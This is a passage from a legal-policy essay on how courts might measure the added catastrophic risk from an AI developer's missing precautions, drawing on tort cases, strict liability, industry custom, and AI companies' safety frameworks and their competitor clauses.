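The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). It read the statute as primarily requiring a lifeguard, so an owner who provided neither a lifeguard nor a sign was responsible for the missing lifeguard, not just the missing sign. It also moved the burden of proof to the motel, which would have to show at a new trial that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. The court reasoned that a lifeguard could have seen what happened, so the motel's failure to provide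 one had deprived the family of evidence.

Both parts of the decision could matter for AI. If a statute let developers choose between a filter and a cheaper alternative, and a developer used neither, a court might use the filter as the baseline. If reasonable care required a developer to keep records of how people used its model, a court might make a developer without records prove that a filter would not have stopped the attack. However, the first part depends on the wording and purpose of a particular statute. The second determines who loses when evidence is missing, and provides no estimate of how much risk the filter would have removed.

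Grady cites the case as an example of courts relaxing cause in fact when a defendant has deliberately left out many highly effective precautions. Tobriner mentions that the motel knew it had no lifeguard, but he shifts the burden mainly because evidence was lost. The opinion therefore gives stronger support to a plaintiff whose evidence is missing because of the developer's negligence than to one who can show only that the developer deliberately left out the filter.

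### Harm outside the risk

Sometimes a precaution would have prevented a harm only by coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch*, an 1899 case that Grady discusses, a rotten tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lawful speed the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But driving more slowly does not reduce the chance that a falling tree will land on a streetcar, so the driver's speeding did not defeat his claim against the town that had failed to cut the tree down. The speeding would have mattered if the tree had fallen 50 feet ahead and the streetcar had run into it, because a slower streetcar is more likely to stop in time.

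An AI developer's omission could have a similar accidental effect. Perhaps installing the filter would have delayed a release from Monday to Tuesday, and a power cut on Monday night disabled the alarms and let thieves steal the newly released model. Installing the filter would have prevented Monday's theft, but beforehand a power cut was just as likely on Tuesday. The expected harm from theft is therefore about the same with or without the filter, and it cancels when the analyst subtracts one risk from the other. An analyst estimating added risk in advance doesn't need the doctrine of proximate cause, which a court would need to exclude the theft afterwards.

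It is less clear what to do when a precaution reliably reduces a second kind of risk. A filter that a developer needs to prevent the misuse of biology might also stop some cyberattacks. If the developer could have foreseen this, preventing cyberattacks is part of the reason to install the filter, and the calculation should include that reduction in risk. If nobody could have foreseen it, a court might exclude the cyberattacks, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, limits liability to harms from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Grady puts more weight on whether the connection is systematic. In one case he describes, a defendant who had let explosive gas build up in a ship's hold was liable even though lightning set it off.

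### What would have happened without the wrong

Teng (2026) proposes an alternative to Robertson's rule of correcting the conduct only as far as necessary. *Loss Counterfactuals* discusses how courts, mainly in England, decide whether a wrong has left someone worse off. Teng argues that the default comparison should be with what would really have happened without the wrong, so far as the parties can prove it. Any such comparison has to replace the wrong with something. For a speeding driver, the obvious replacement is the same journey at a lawful speed, but Teng would let the driver prove that they would have flown instead.

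The British judge Lord Leggatt has proposed a rule closer to Robertson's. If a driver does 40 miles per hour where the limit is 30, Lord Leggatt would imagine the driver doing 30, not 29. Teng would accept this only as a starting assumption that evidence can displace. Teng's examples include an English case in which a council negligently failed to prune its poplar trees. In earlier years it had pruned them more than the law required, which was evidence that it would have done so again.

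Evidence of this kind could change the baseline for an AI developer. Internal plans might show that if the company had added the filter and the vetting, it would also have added the third step. The baseline chance of a catastrophe would then be 13 in 10,000, and the added risk $700 million. If the plans showed instead that the company would have cancelled the release, the baseline chance would be 12 in 10,000 and the added risk $800 million.

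Teng's main reasons for this default are that it is closer to the truth, isolates the effect of the wrong, and avoids fixed assumptions that systematically favour one side. Teng answers the objection that nobody can know what would have happened by arguing that courts already make findings about disputed past events from incomplete evidence, and need only decide what is more likely than not.

These reasons are good when the aim is to compensate someone for an actual loss, which is Teng's subject, but weaker when the aim is to measure carelessness. If two developers left out the same filter and the same vetting, with the same effects, but one had more ambitious safety plans, Teng's default would assign that developer more added risk. Robertson's rule would assign $600 million to both, so it fits better with a charge for falling short of reasonable care.

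Teng also accepts exceptions when there are good reasons for them. The most relevant one stops a wrongdoer from relying on another wrong that would have caused the same harm. Without it, a developer that failed to install a filter could argue that it would have carelessly left the filter switched off anyway. Another exception concerns changes in the law. The British government could not avoid paying damages for unlawful detention by arguing that it would have changed the law if it had known about the problem.

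### Evidence from tests with and without safeguards

To do any of these calculations, a court needs to know how much the missing precaution would have reduced the risk. Developers can supply part of the answer by testing a model with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should report both sets of results. The tests without safeguards use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they indicate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections. The tests with safeguards indicate what an attacker could do with the version that customers use.

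Either set of results can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still be very dangerous if someone gets around the refusals, and one that agrees to help with everything may be fairly safe if it knows too little to help an attacker.

A plaintiff who complains about a missing filter needs a more specific comparison than one between no safeguards and all the existing safeguards, which measures the effect of the whole set. To find out what the filter would have added, the developer would have to test the released version with and without it. Vetting affects who can use the model, not how it answers, so it needs a different kind of test, such as submitting fictitious applications for access. Researchers could also add a group to the uplift trials. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a further group using the same models with the safety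 classifiers switched on would have helped to show how much protection a filter provides.

These results can make a safeguard look better than it is. Bowen and colleagues point out that testers can't find every jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), so tests with safeguards show only the minimum harm an attacker could do. Suppose testers conclude that the filter would stop 80 percent of attacks by the developer's users. Those users account for a risk of 10 in 10,000, so the filter seems to remove 8 in 10,000, or $800 million a year. If half of the people it stopped would eventually have found a way around it, the correct figure is $400 million. Relying on the test would double the developer's apparent added risk from leaving the filter out.

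Users can run open-weight models on their own computers, where requests never pass through the developer's filter, and can retrain them to stop refusing. For these models, tests without safeguards therefore better reflect what an attacker would have, and a plaintiff would have to name a precaution that still works after release.

Few companies published results both with and without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues reviewed their practices in early 2025. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests on a version that rarely refused, but not the corresponding results with safeguards. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons was a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside evaluators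 mostly tested versions with safeguards, possibly because they had limited access to versions without them.

There are several likely reasons for this. A version without safeguards may not exist until the company builds one, because developers often train a model to be capable and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. Detailed results could help attackers. Legal pressure was also weak. California's SB 1047 did not explicitly require both kinds of tests, and the governor vetoed it. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers did ask for a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, but it was not final. Companies may also have kept quiet because a published comparison could help a plaintiff show how much a missing safeguard mattered.

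A plaintiff in a US lawsuit could demand unpublished test results during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If the developer had never run the tests, the plaintiff would have to rely on expert estimates or persuade the court to shift the burden of proof, as the court did in *Haft*.

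## When the missing precaution was not to release the model

The precautions considered so far all left the model on the market. A plaintiff could instead allege that the untaken precaution was withholding the model, because even a careful release was a mistake. If a court agreed, the reasonable-care baseline would be the same as the no-deployment baseline, because a developer taking reasonable care would not have released the model.

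### Applying the cost test to the release

To decide whether a careful developer would have released the model, a court has to know how much good the model does. Suppose the model in the invented example is worth $250 million a year to everyone who gains from it, after ordinary running costs but before the cost of the missing filter and vetting. Those precautions cost $150 million a year and would still leave $200 million a year of residual risk. Even a careful release would therefore produce a net loss of $100 million a year.

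Hand's test leads to the same conclusion. Withholding the model would give up $100 million a year, which is the benefit of a careful release minus the cost of the care, but it would remove $200 million of expected harm, so releasing the model was negligent. The court would then compare the actual yearly chance of 20 in 10,000 with a baseline of 12 in 10,000 instead of 14, and value the added risk at $800 million instead of $600 million.

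If the model's benefit were more than $350 million a year, a careful release would do more good than harm, and the figure would go back to $600 million. So if the benefit is close to $350 million, a small disagreement about its size could change the figure by $200 million.

The court has to compare withholding the model with a careful release, as well as with the careless release that happened. Suppose the model is worth $500 million a year. Withholding it would give up that $500 million but avert $800 million of expected harm, so it would have been better than the careless release. A careful release would have been better still, with a net value of $150 million a year. The developer's mistake was therefore to release the model carelessly, and the added risk, measured against a careful release, is $600 million.

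The benefit also has to be measured against the same baseline as the risk. If the court assumes that some dangerous users would have switched to rival models, it should assume that ordinary customers would have switched too. A customer who would have been nearly as happy with a rival's model loses little if this one is never released. The developer's revenue can therefore overstate the benefit, but it can also understate it, because customers may gain more than they pay and other people may gain without paying.

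### Why courts usually judge care and not activity level

Installing a filter is a form of care, whereas releasing the model is a question of activity level, meaning whether and how much someone engages in an activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, mathematically modeled what happens when courts examine only care. Drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they ignore those accidents when they decide how much to drive. They keep adding trips until another one would be worth nothing to them, although the best stopping point for society is where the benefit of another trip just equals the extra expected harm to pedestrians.

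Sellers have the same problem. A taxi company that takes due care doesn't pay for the remaining accidents, so its fares don't include their cost and customers take too many rides. In the AI example, a careful developer whose customers paid the full $250 million would have $100 million left after paying for the precautions, so it would release the model, and strangers would bear the $200 million of residual risk.

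Courts have practical reasons for asking whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worthwhile. To judge whether trips were worthwhile, they would have to put a value on each one. And if someone drove 10 percent too much, nobody could show that the accident happened on one of the excess trips. Courts have mostly been just as reluctant to call running a refinery or selling swimming pools negligent.

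Proof is less of a problem for an AI model, because a release is a single decision and is usually documented. If the release was wrongful, everything users did with the model followed from that wrong. Suppose a catastrophe happens and evidence shows that the attackers were among this developer's users, who account for 10 of the 20 in 10,000. Withholding the model would have removed 8 of those 10, so there is an 80 percent probability that it would have prevented the catastrophe, compared with 60 percent for the filter and the vetting. Valuing the activity is no easier, though, because a court would have to estimate the benefit of everything people do with a general-purpose model, from homework to drug research.

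Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, argue that negligence law can also cause too little activity, because a firm may stay small to avoid having to take a precaution. In the AI example, the filter costs $20 million a year and removes $400 million of expected harm. If the developer served only 4 percent of its users, and the risk fell in proportion, the filter would remove only $16 million of expected harm, less than its cost, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Grady, in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, accepts that the problem is central to negligence law but disputes how it arises. Too much activity is probably the greater danger with frontier AI, since developers have strong commercial reasons to seek as many customers as possible.

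### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that it also accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance. This is not an ordinary negligence suit, and the court could decide it without quantifying any company's added risk.

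The plaintiffs' argument shows how a claim about a missing precaution can become a case against the whole activity. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies being sued know of no reliable way to control their systems. If that is true, no filter or monitoring system would be good enough, and the only adequate precaution is to stop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.

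California's attorney general makes a different kind of claim in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accusing OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The attorney general accepts that AI could bring great benefits if companies develop it safely. The natural baseline is the same development with the missing safeguards added.

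Other states have asked for orders that fall between these positions. Claims Journal reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order requires a precaution and, by default, bars development until the company has taken it.

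The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders on the danger of AI, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These statements are evidence of absolute risk, but they don't show how much of that risk would disappear if these five companies stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, partly by getting competitors to copy its safety practices.

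That argument is weaker against an order that would also stop Anthropic's main American rivals. Amodei's other objection to a halt, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would still apply. The relevant baseline would be a world where existing models stayed in use, these five companies built no new ones, and developers elsewhere continued. Neither no-deployment world in the invented example matches this baseline.

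### Alternative designs and delayed releases

Product liability brings courts closer to judging whether a product should exist. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a plaintiff who claims a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For an AI model, the alternative might be a similar model whose training data left out detailed material on making viruses. The court would then use a world with the redesigned model as its baseline. A catastrophe might be less likely each year in that world than in one with the original model and a good filter, particularly if the developer had published the weights.

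The more the alternative differs from the original product, the more the claim resembles an objection to selling the product at all. Courts have resisted such claims. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to judge a Volkswagen van by the crash protection of an ordinary passenger car. A developer could similarly argue that a model that can only do arithmetic is not an alternative design for a general-purpose assistant. The *Restatement* allows that some products are so dangerous and so nearly useless that selling them is wrong even if no safer design exists; a standard example is the exploding cigar. A general-purpose AI model is unlikely to qualify because it has many valuable uses.

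A developer can also delay a release, or stage it by giving access to a small group first. A delay temporarily reduces the activity level and gives the developer time to take more care. Suppose the model is worth $400 million a year and the developer could wait three months before a careful release. During the wait, the developer might discover a free improvement that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe after release from 14 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. The table shows the first year, assuming that the cost of the filter and vetting starts only at release.

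| Choice | Benefit | Cost of care | Residual risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful release now | $400 million | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Three-month wait, no improvement found | $300 million | $112.5 million | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| Three-month wait, improvement found | $300 million | $112.5 million | $75 million | $112.5 million |

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, the wait only delays a worthwhile release. But if it could have expected to find the improvement, releasing immediately was careless. The baseline for the first year would then be three months without the model and nine months with the improved version, for a total expected harm of $1.275 billion. The actual release had an expected harm of $2 billion, so the added risk would be $725 million, between the $600 million and $800 million of the simpler cases.

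A staged release can have the same structure. If early use at a tenth of the normal scale would have revealed the weakness, the court would imagine a small release followed by a large release of the corrected model.

Forecasters have tried to estimate what one real delay changed. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No safety incident prompted the delay.

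The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research and development continued during the delay, and so did much of the progress that leads to dangerous capabilities.

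A rule that slowed the research itself would have more effect. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland reports that applying this wait to every model improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

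These estimates are useful because they compare a world with the delay to one without it, instead of assuming that six weeks of waiting adds six weeks of safety. But they measure time, which a court interested in added risk would need to convert into expected harm. In the invented example, keeping a careful release off the market for three days would avoid less than $2 million in expected harm. The estimates also leave out the improvements to security and alignment that were Anthropic's reason for waiting. If those improvements work, they could matter far more than the two or three days.

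The size of the effect also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announced delay changed little. In a lawsuit, the company's internal schedules could settle this.

Companies could achieve more by delaying together than alone, but a joint delay carries legal risks. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. A plaintiff who argues that the defendant should have delayed is therefore safer proposing a delay that the defendant could have made alone, even if it would have achieved less.

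### Charging for residual risk through strict liability

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a way to make a developer pay for residual risk without deciding that the release was careless. Grady points out that the plaintiff then doesn't have to identify a precaution the defendant failed to take. But the defendant still isn't liable if the accident would have happened without its activity. The court therefore compares what happened with a world in which the activity didn't take place, which for an AI release is the no-deployment baseline.

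Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* sets two main conditions for treating an activity as abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

The requirement that everyone take reasonable care could cause difficulty in misuse cases. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so a developer could argue that the danger comes from the terrorist and not from the release. This argument applies poorly to an accident in which the developer loses control of its own system. It might also fail in some misuse cases. Grady cites a 1978 Alaska case in which the owner of an explosives store was strictly liable after criminals deliberately set off the explosives.

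Common use is another obstacle to strict liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, shows that courts can interpret it broadly enough to cover operating a dam, irrigating crops and displaying fireworks. Even an activity carried out by a single company, such as distributing natural gas, can count as common if it is pervasive in the community. A plaintiff would argue that releasing frontier models is uncommon because only a few companies do it, and a developer would reply that people use those models everywhere.

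Shavell thinks the law should drop this condition, because a dangerous activity doesn't become safer when more people engage in it, and the total harm grows. Shavell found no other country with the same condition, and traces it to the advisers who wrote the first *Restatement* in 1938, not to earlier court decisions.

Strict liability would not cover every harm from an abnormally dangerous activity. Grady gives the example of a machine that is dangerous because it throws rocks. Someone who complains about its noise has to rely on another rule. Similarly, if a court imposed strict liability on AI developers because their models could help someone make biological weapons, the developers would not necessarily be strictly liable when a chatbot defamed somebody.

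Strict liability would not make a developer liable for every effect of releasing a model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese companies learn from it. This puts pressure on OpenAI, which takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. Meta's release contributed to the harm, but Weil considers it implausible that Meta would be liable. A full no-deployment baseline would include such effects, though a court would probably exclude them as too remote.

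### The dispute over strict liability for frontier AI

Weil argues that developers should pay for the risks they impose on others, as polluters do under a carbon tax. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. It would reward developers for inventing new safety methods, whereas negligence law only requires them to adopt established ones.

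Strict liability would also make the developer weigh the model's benefit against its costs, a calculation that courts find difficult. In the invented example, if customers would pay $250 million for the model, and the developer expected to spend $150 million on care and $200 million on damages, it would not release the model, and no court would have to estimate the benefit.

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. By Weil's account, they worry that strict liability could hinder innovation, especially because AI development also benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose the model is worth $500 million a year to society but customers pay only $300 million. A careful release would be worth $150 million after all its costs, but a strictly liable developer would lose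 $50 million and abandon it. Weil would subsidise the wider benefits rather than let developers ignore the risks. A subsidy of just over $50 million a year would be enough, but to set it the government would have to estimate the benefit instead of the court.

They also doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms. Suppose the developer could pay at most $50 billion after a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected payment for the residual risk would then be $10 million a year instead of $200 million, and it would release the model worth $250 million even though the release causes a net loss to society. Weil agrees that existing law falls short here and proposes punitive damages in smaller cases and compulsory insurance. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, so insurance could close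 only part of the gap.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also worry that courts may develop the law too slowly. Weil replies that legislatures could set the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. That is a good reason to prefer a statute to waiting for a court to apply section 20, whose condition about common use has little to do with how much risk a release adds.

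## Comparing with what other developers do

A developer accused of carelessness may reply that it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In the invented example, a court that accepted industry custom as the baseline would put the added risk at only $100 million a year.

A developer that had exactly matched its rivals would show no added risk under this baseline, even if the whole industry were equally careless. The chance of a catastrophe would have been 19 in 10,000, while reasonable care would have lowered it to 14 in 10,000. The baseline would therefore leave out the developer's shortfall from reasonable care, which would have been $500 million a year.

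### What custom proves in court

American negligence law generally treats custom as evidence of reasonable care and lets the jury decide how much weight to give it. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided in an opinion by Learned Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm forecasts. One master testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard them.

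Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but he still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that neglecting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. The trial judge had also held the owner liable, but because he found that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios.

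Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)* states the modern rule. Following a custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury can find otherwise in either case. Custom therefore helps a court decide what reasonable care would have been. Once the court decides that reasonable care would have lowered the chance to 14 in 10,000, it subtracts 14 from 20, and the rivals' conduct no longer affects the result.

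One careful rival's practice can help a plaintiff more than the whole industry's. The tug company that supplied radios showed that they were available and practical. If one AI company already runs a full misuse filter, a plaintiff can cite that filter's cost and performance instead of relying entirely on an expert's estimate.

Courts defer more to custom in medical malpractice cases, where a doctor who follows the profession's practice traditionally isn't negligent even if a jury would have wanted more care. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

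AI developers could argue for similar deference because jurors understand frontier models no better than they understand surgery. But medical custom comes from long experience with patients whose outcomes doctors can observe, and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from. Patients can also choose their doctors, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe might never have been the developer's customers. Companies have less commercial reason to protect strangers than to protect customers, who can leave if they feel unsafe, so an industry could settle on too little care and stay profitable.

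### How safety frameworks refer to competitors

AI companies make such comparisons in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on catastrophic risks and the safeguards those risks call for. Williams and colleagues found thirteen published frameworks in October 2025. At least six, those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

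Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used the comparison to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to need special treatment. Amazon asked how much a model would help an attacker beyond existing research and tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft's comparison included the open-weight models then available. Meta's test was the most demanding. A model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under this test, if two companies released models that were equally helpful to an attacker, each could argue that its own was not critical.

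Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also let the comparison affect how strong their safeguards had to be. In its September 2025 framework, for example, Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommended security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it "rigorously" confirms that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. The clause dates from April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism.

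Under the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it decides whether the safeguards for any new deployment are sufficient. The conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival apply to adjustments under the separate clause, and the framework doesn't repeat them for this ordinary review. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its own.

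Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version was broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has occurred. Anthropic's clause also did not require it to remain safer than the other developer.

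### Anthropic's 2026 procedure

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The May 2025 version described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The old clause was an exception to a strict commitment, and the company has less need of it now that the commitment itself is weaker.

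The policy adds a procedure for arguments about marginal risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The report must cover four more topics if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, but decides to go ahead partly because its own contribution is small. These topics are how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

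The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If the argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

This makes the comparison easier to examine, and a court could use the report to learn which rivals Anthropic had in mind. But the procedure sets no level of risk at which the argument stops being acceptable. The extra approval also depends on how someone classifies the argument. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret it, so the same person might both approve a report and decide that it doesn't need the board's approval.

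Comparisons with competitors can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make the argument.

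Under a third promise, if even one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. A plaintiff would point to a careful rival in court in a similar way.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, where Williams works, concludes that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This would be an example of the process the change is meant to address, because Anthropic's weaker commitment would become part of the custom that others compare themselves with.

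### Revisions since the 2025 review

Several of these texts have since changed or are about to. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. The existing framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The competitor clause also applies at that level, so whether OpenAI keeps it in the revision matters for the most dangerous models.

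OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with California and EU law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars the company from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough, and this rule has no exception for when rivals are less careful. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't change the baseline.

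In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta describes the new version as significantly more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework the same month. The wording that Williams and colleagues quote from both companies is therefore evidence of what the companies were willing to publish in 2025, and a court judging a later release would have to consult the later text.

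The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to secure it against theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code lets a company use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against other dangers.

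### Why one company's safeguards may achieve little

The best argument for considering competitors is that a safeguard may do little good if dangerous users can easily go elsewhere. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning everyone would be better off if all companies acted, but no company gains enough by acting alone.

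Suppose two developers could each add a safeguard costing $130 million a year. If only one adds it, most of the dangerous users move to the other developer, and the expected harm falls by $50 million. If both add it, these users can't avoid the safeguard by switching, and the expected harm falls by $400 million, for a combined cost of $260 million. If neither adds it, a court applying Hand's test to either developer, taking the other's conduct as given, would compare the $130 million cost with only $50 million of averted harm and find that developer not negligent.

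If one developer adopts the safeguard anyway, the other's safeguard would then avert a further $350 million for $130 million, so leaving it out would be careless. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring both to adopt the safeguard.

Rivals' conduct can therefore affect what reasonable care requires, even though matching them is no defence by itself. It is a reason to estimate the effect of each precaution realistically, but it doesn't justify using the rivals' level of precaution as the baseline. Rivals' carelessness is a much better reason for leaving out expensive precautions than cheap ones. In the main example, the misuse filter costs $20 million and removes $400 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be reasonable only if additional switching to rivals cancelled more than 95 percent of that benefit. For the stronger vetting, which costs $130 million and removes $200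 million of expected harm, the threshold is 35 percent.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is close to the right test, because it considers the change's effect on the world and not only how the company compares with a rival. If a careful developer in the example relaxed its precautions to match its rivals, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from 14 in 10,000 to 19 in 10,000. That would add $500 million a year in expected harm, so the developer couldn't honestly say that the overall risk had stayed about the same.

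Companies may also have a commercial motive. Williams and colleagues note that safeguards take time and money, although no company openly gives this reason for the comparison in its framework. They add that strong safeguards can attract customers and talented staff, prepare a company for later regulation and protect its reputation. Staying safer than a rival may therefore cost a company less than it first appears.

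### Why the comparison is hard to make

To show that it can safely lower its safeguards, a company has to establish that a rival's model is dangerously capable, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If these three judgments were independent and the company were 80 percent sure of each, it would be only about 51 percent sure that all three were correct.

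Companies find it hard to establish the first point even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before determining whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model might have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, come from different methods or exaggerate what the model can do.

The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and others don't show in a model's answers. For example, a company that sees a rival's model answer a dangerous question may not know that the rival monitors accounts and bans people who ask such questions. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Companies could learn more by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but outsiders can't easily observe everything a company does internally.

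A company is likely to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards. Both mistakes make it easier to justify weakening its own safeguards, which it may want to do under commercial pressure. The opposite mistakes would lead it to keep safeguards that achieve little, which would waste money but not increase the danger.

For the third point, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of deliberate misuse to stay level, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

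- Dangerous users know about the rival's poorly protected model. They may not, and might simply try the best-known model first.
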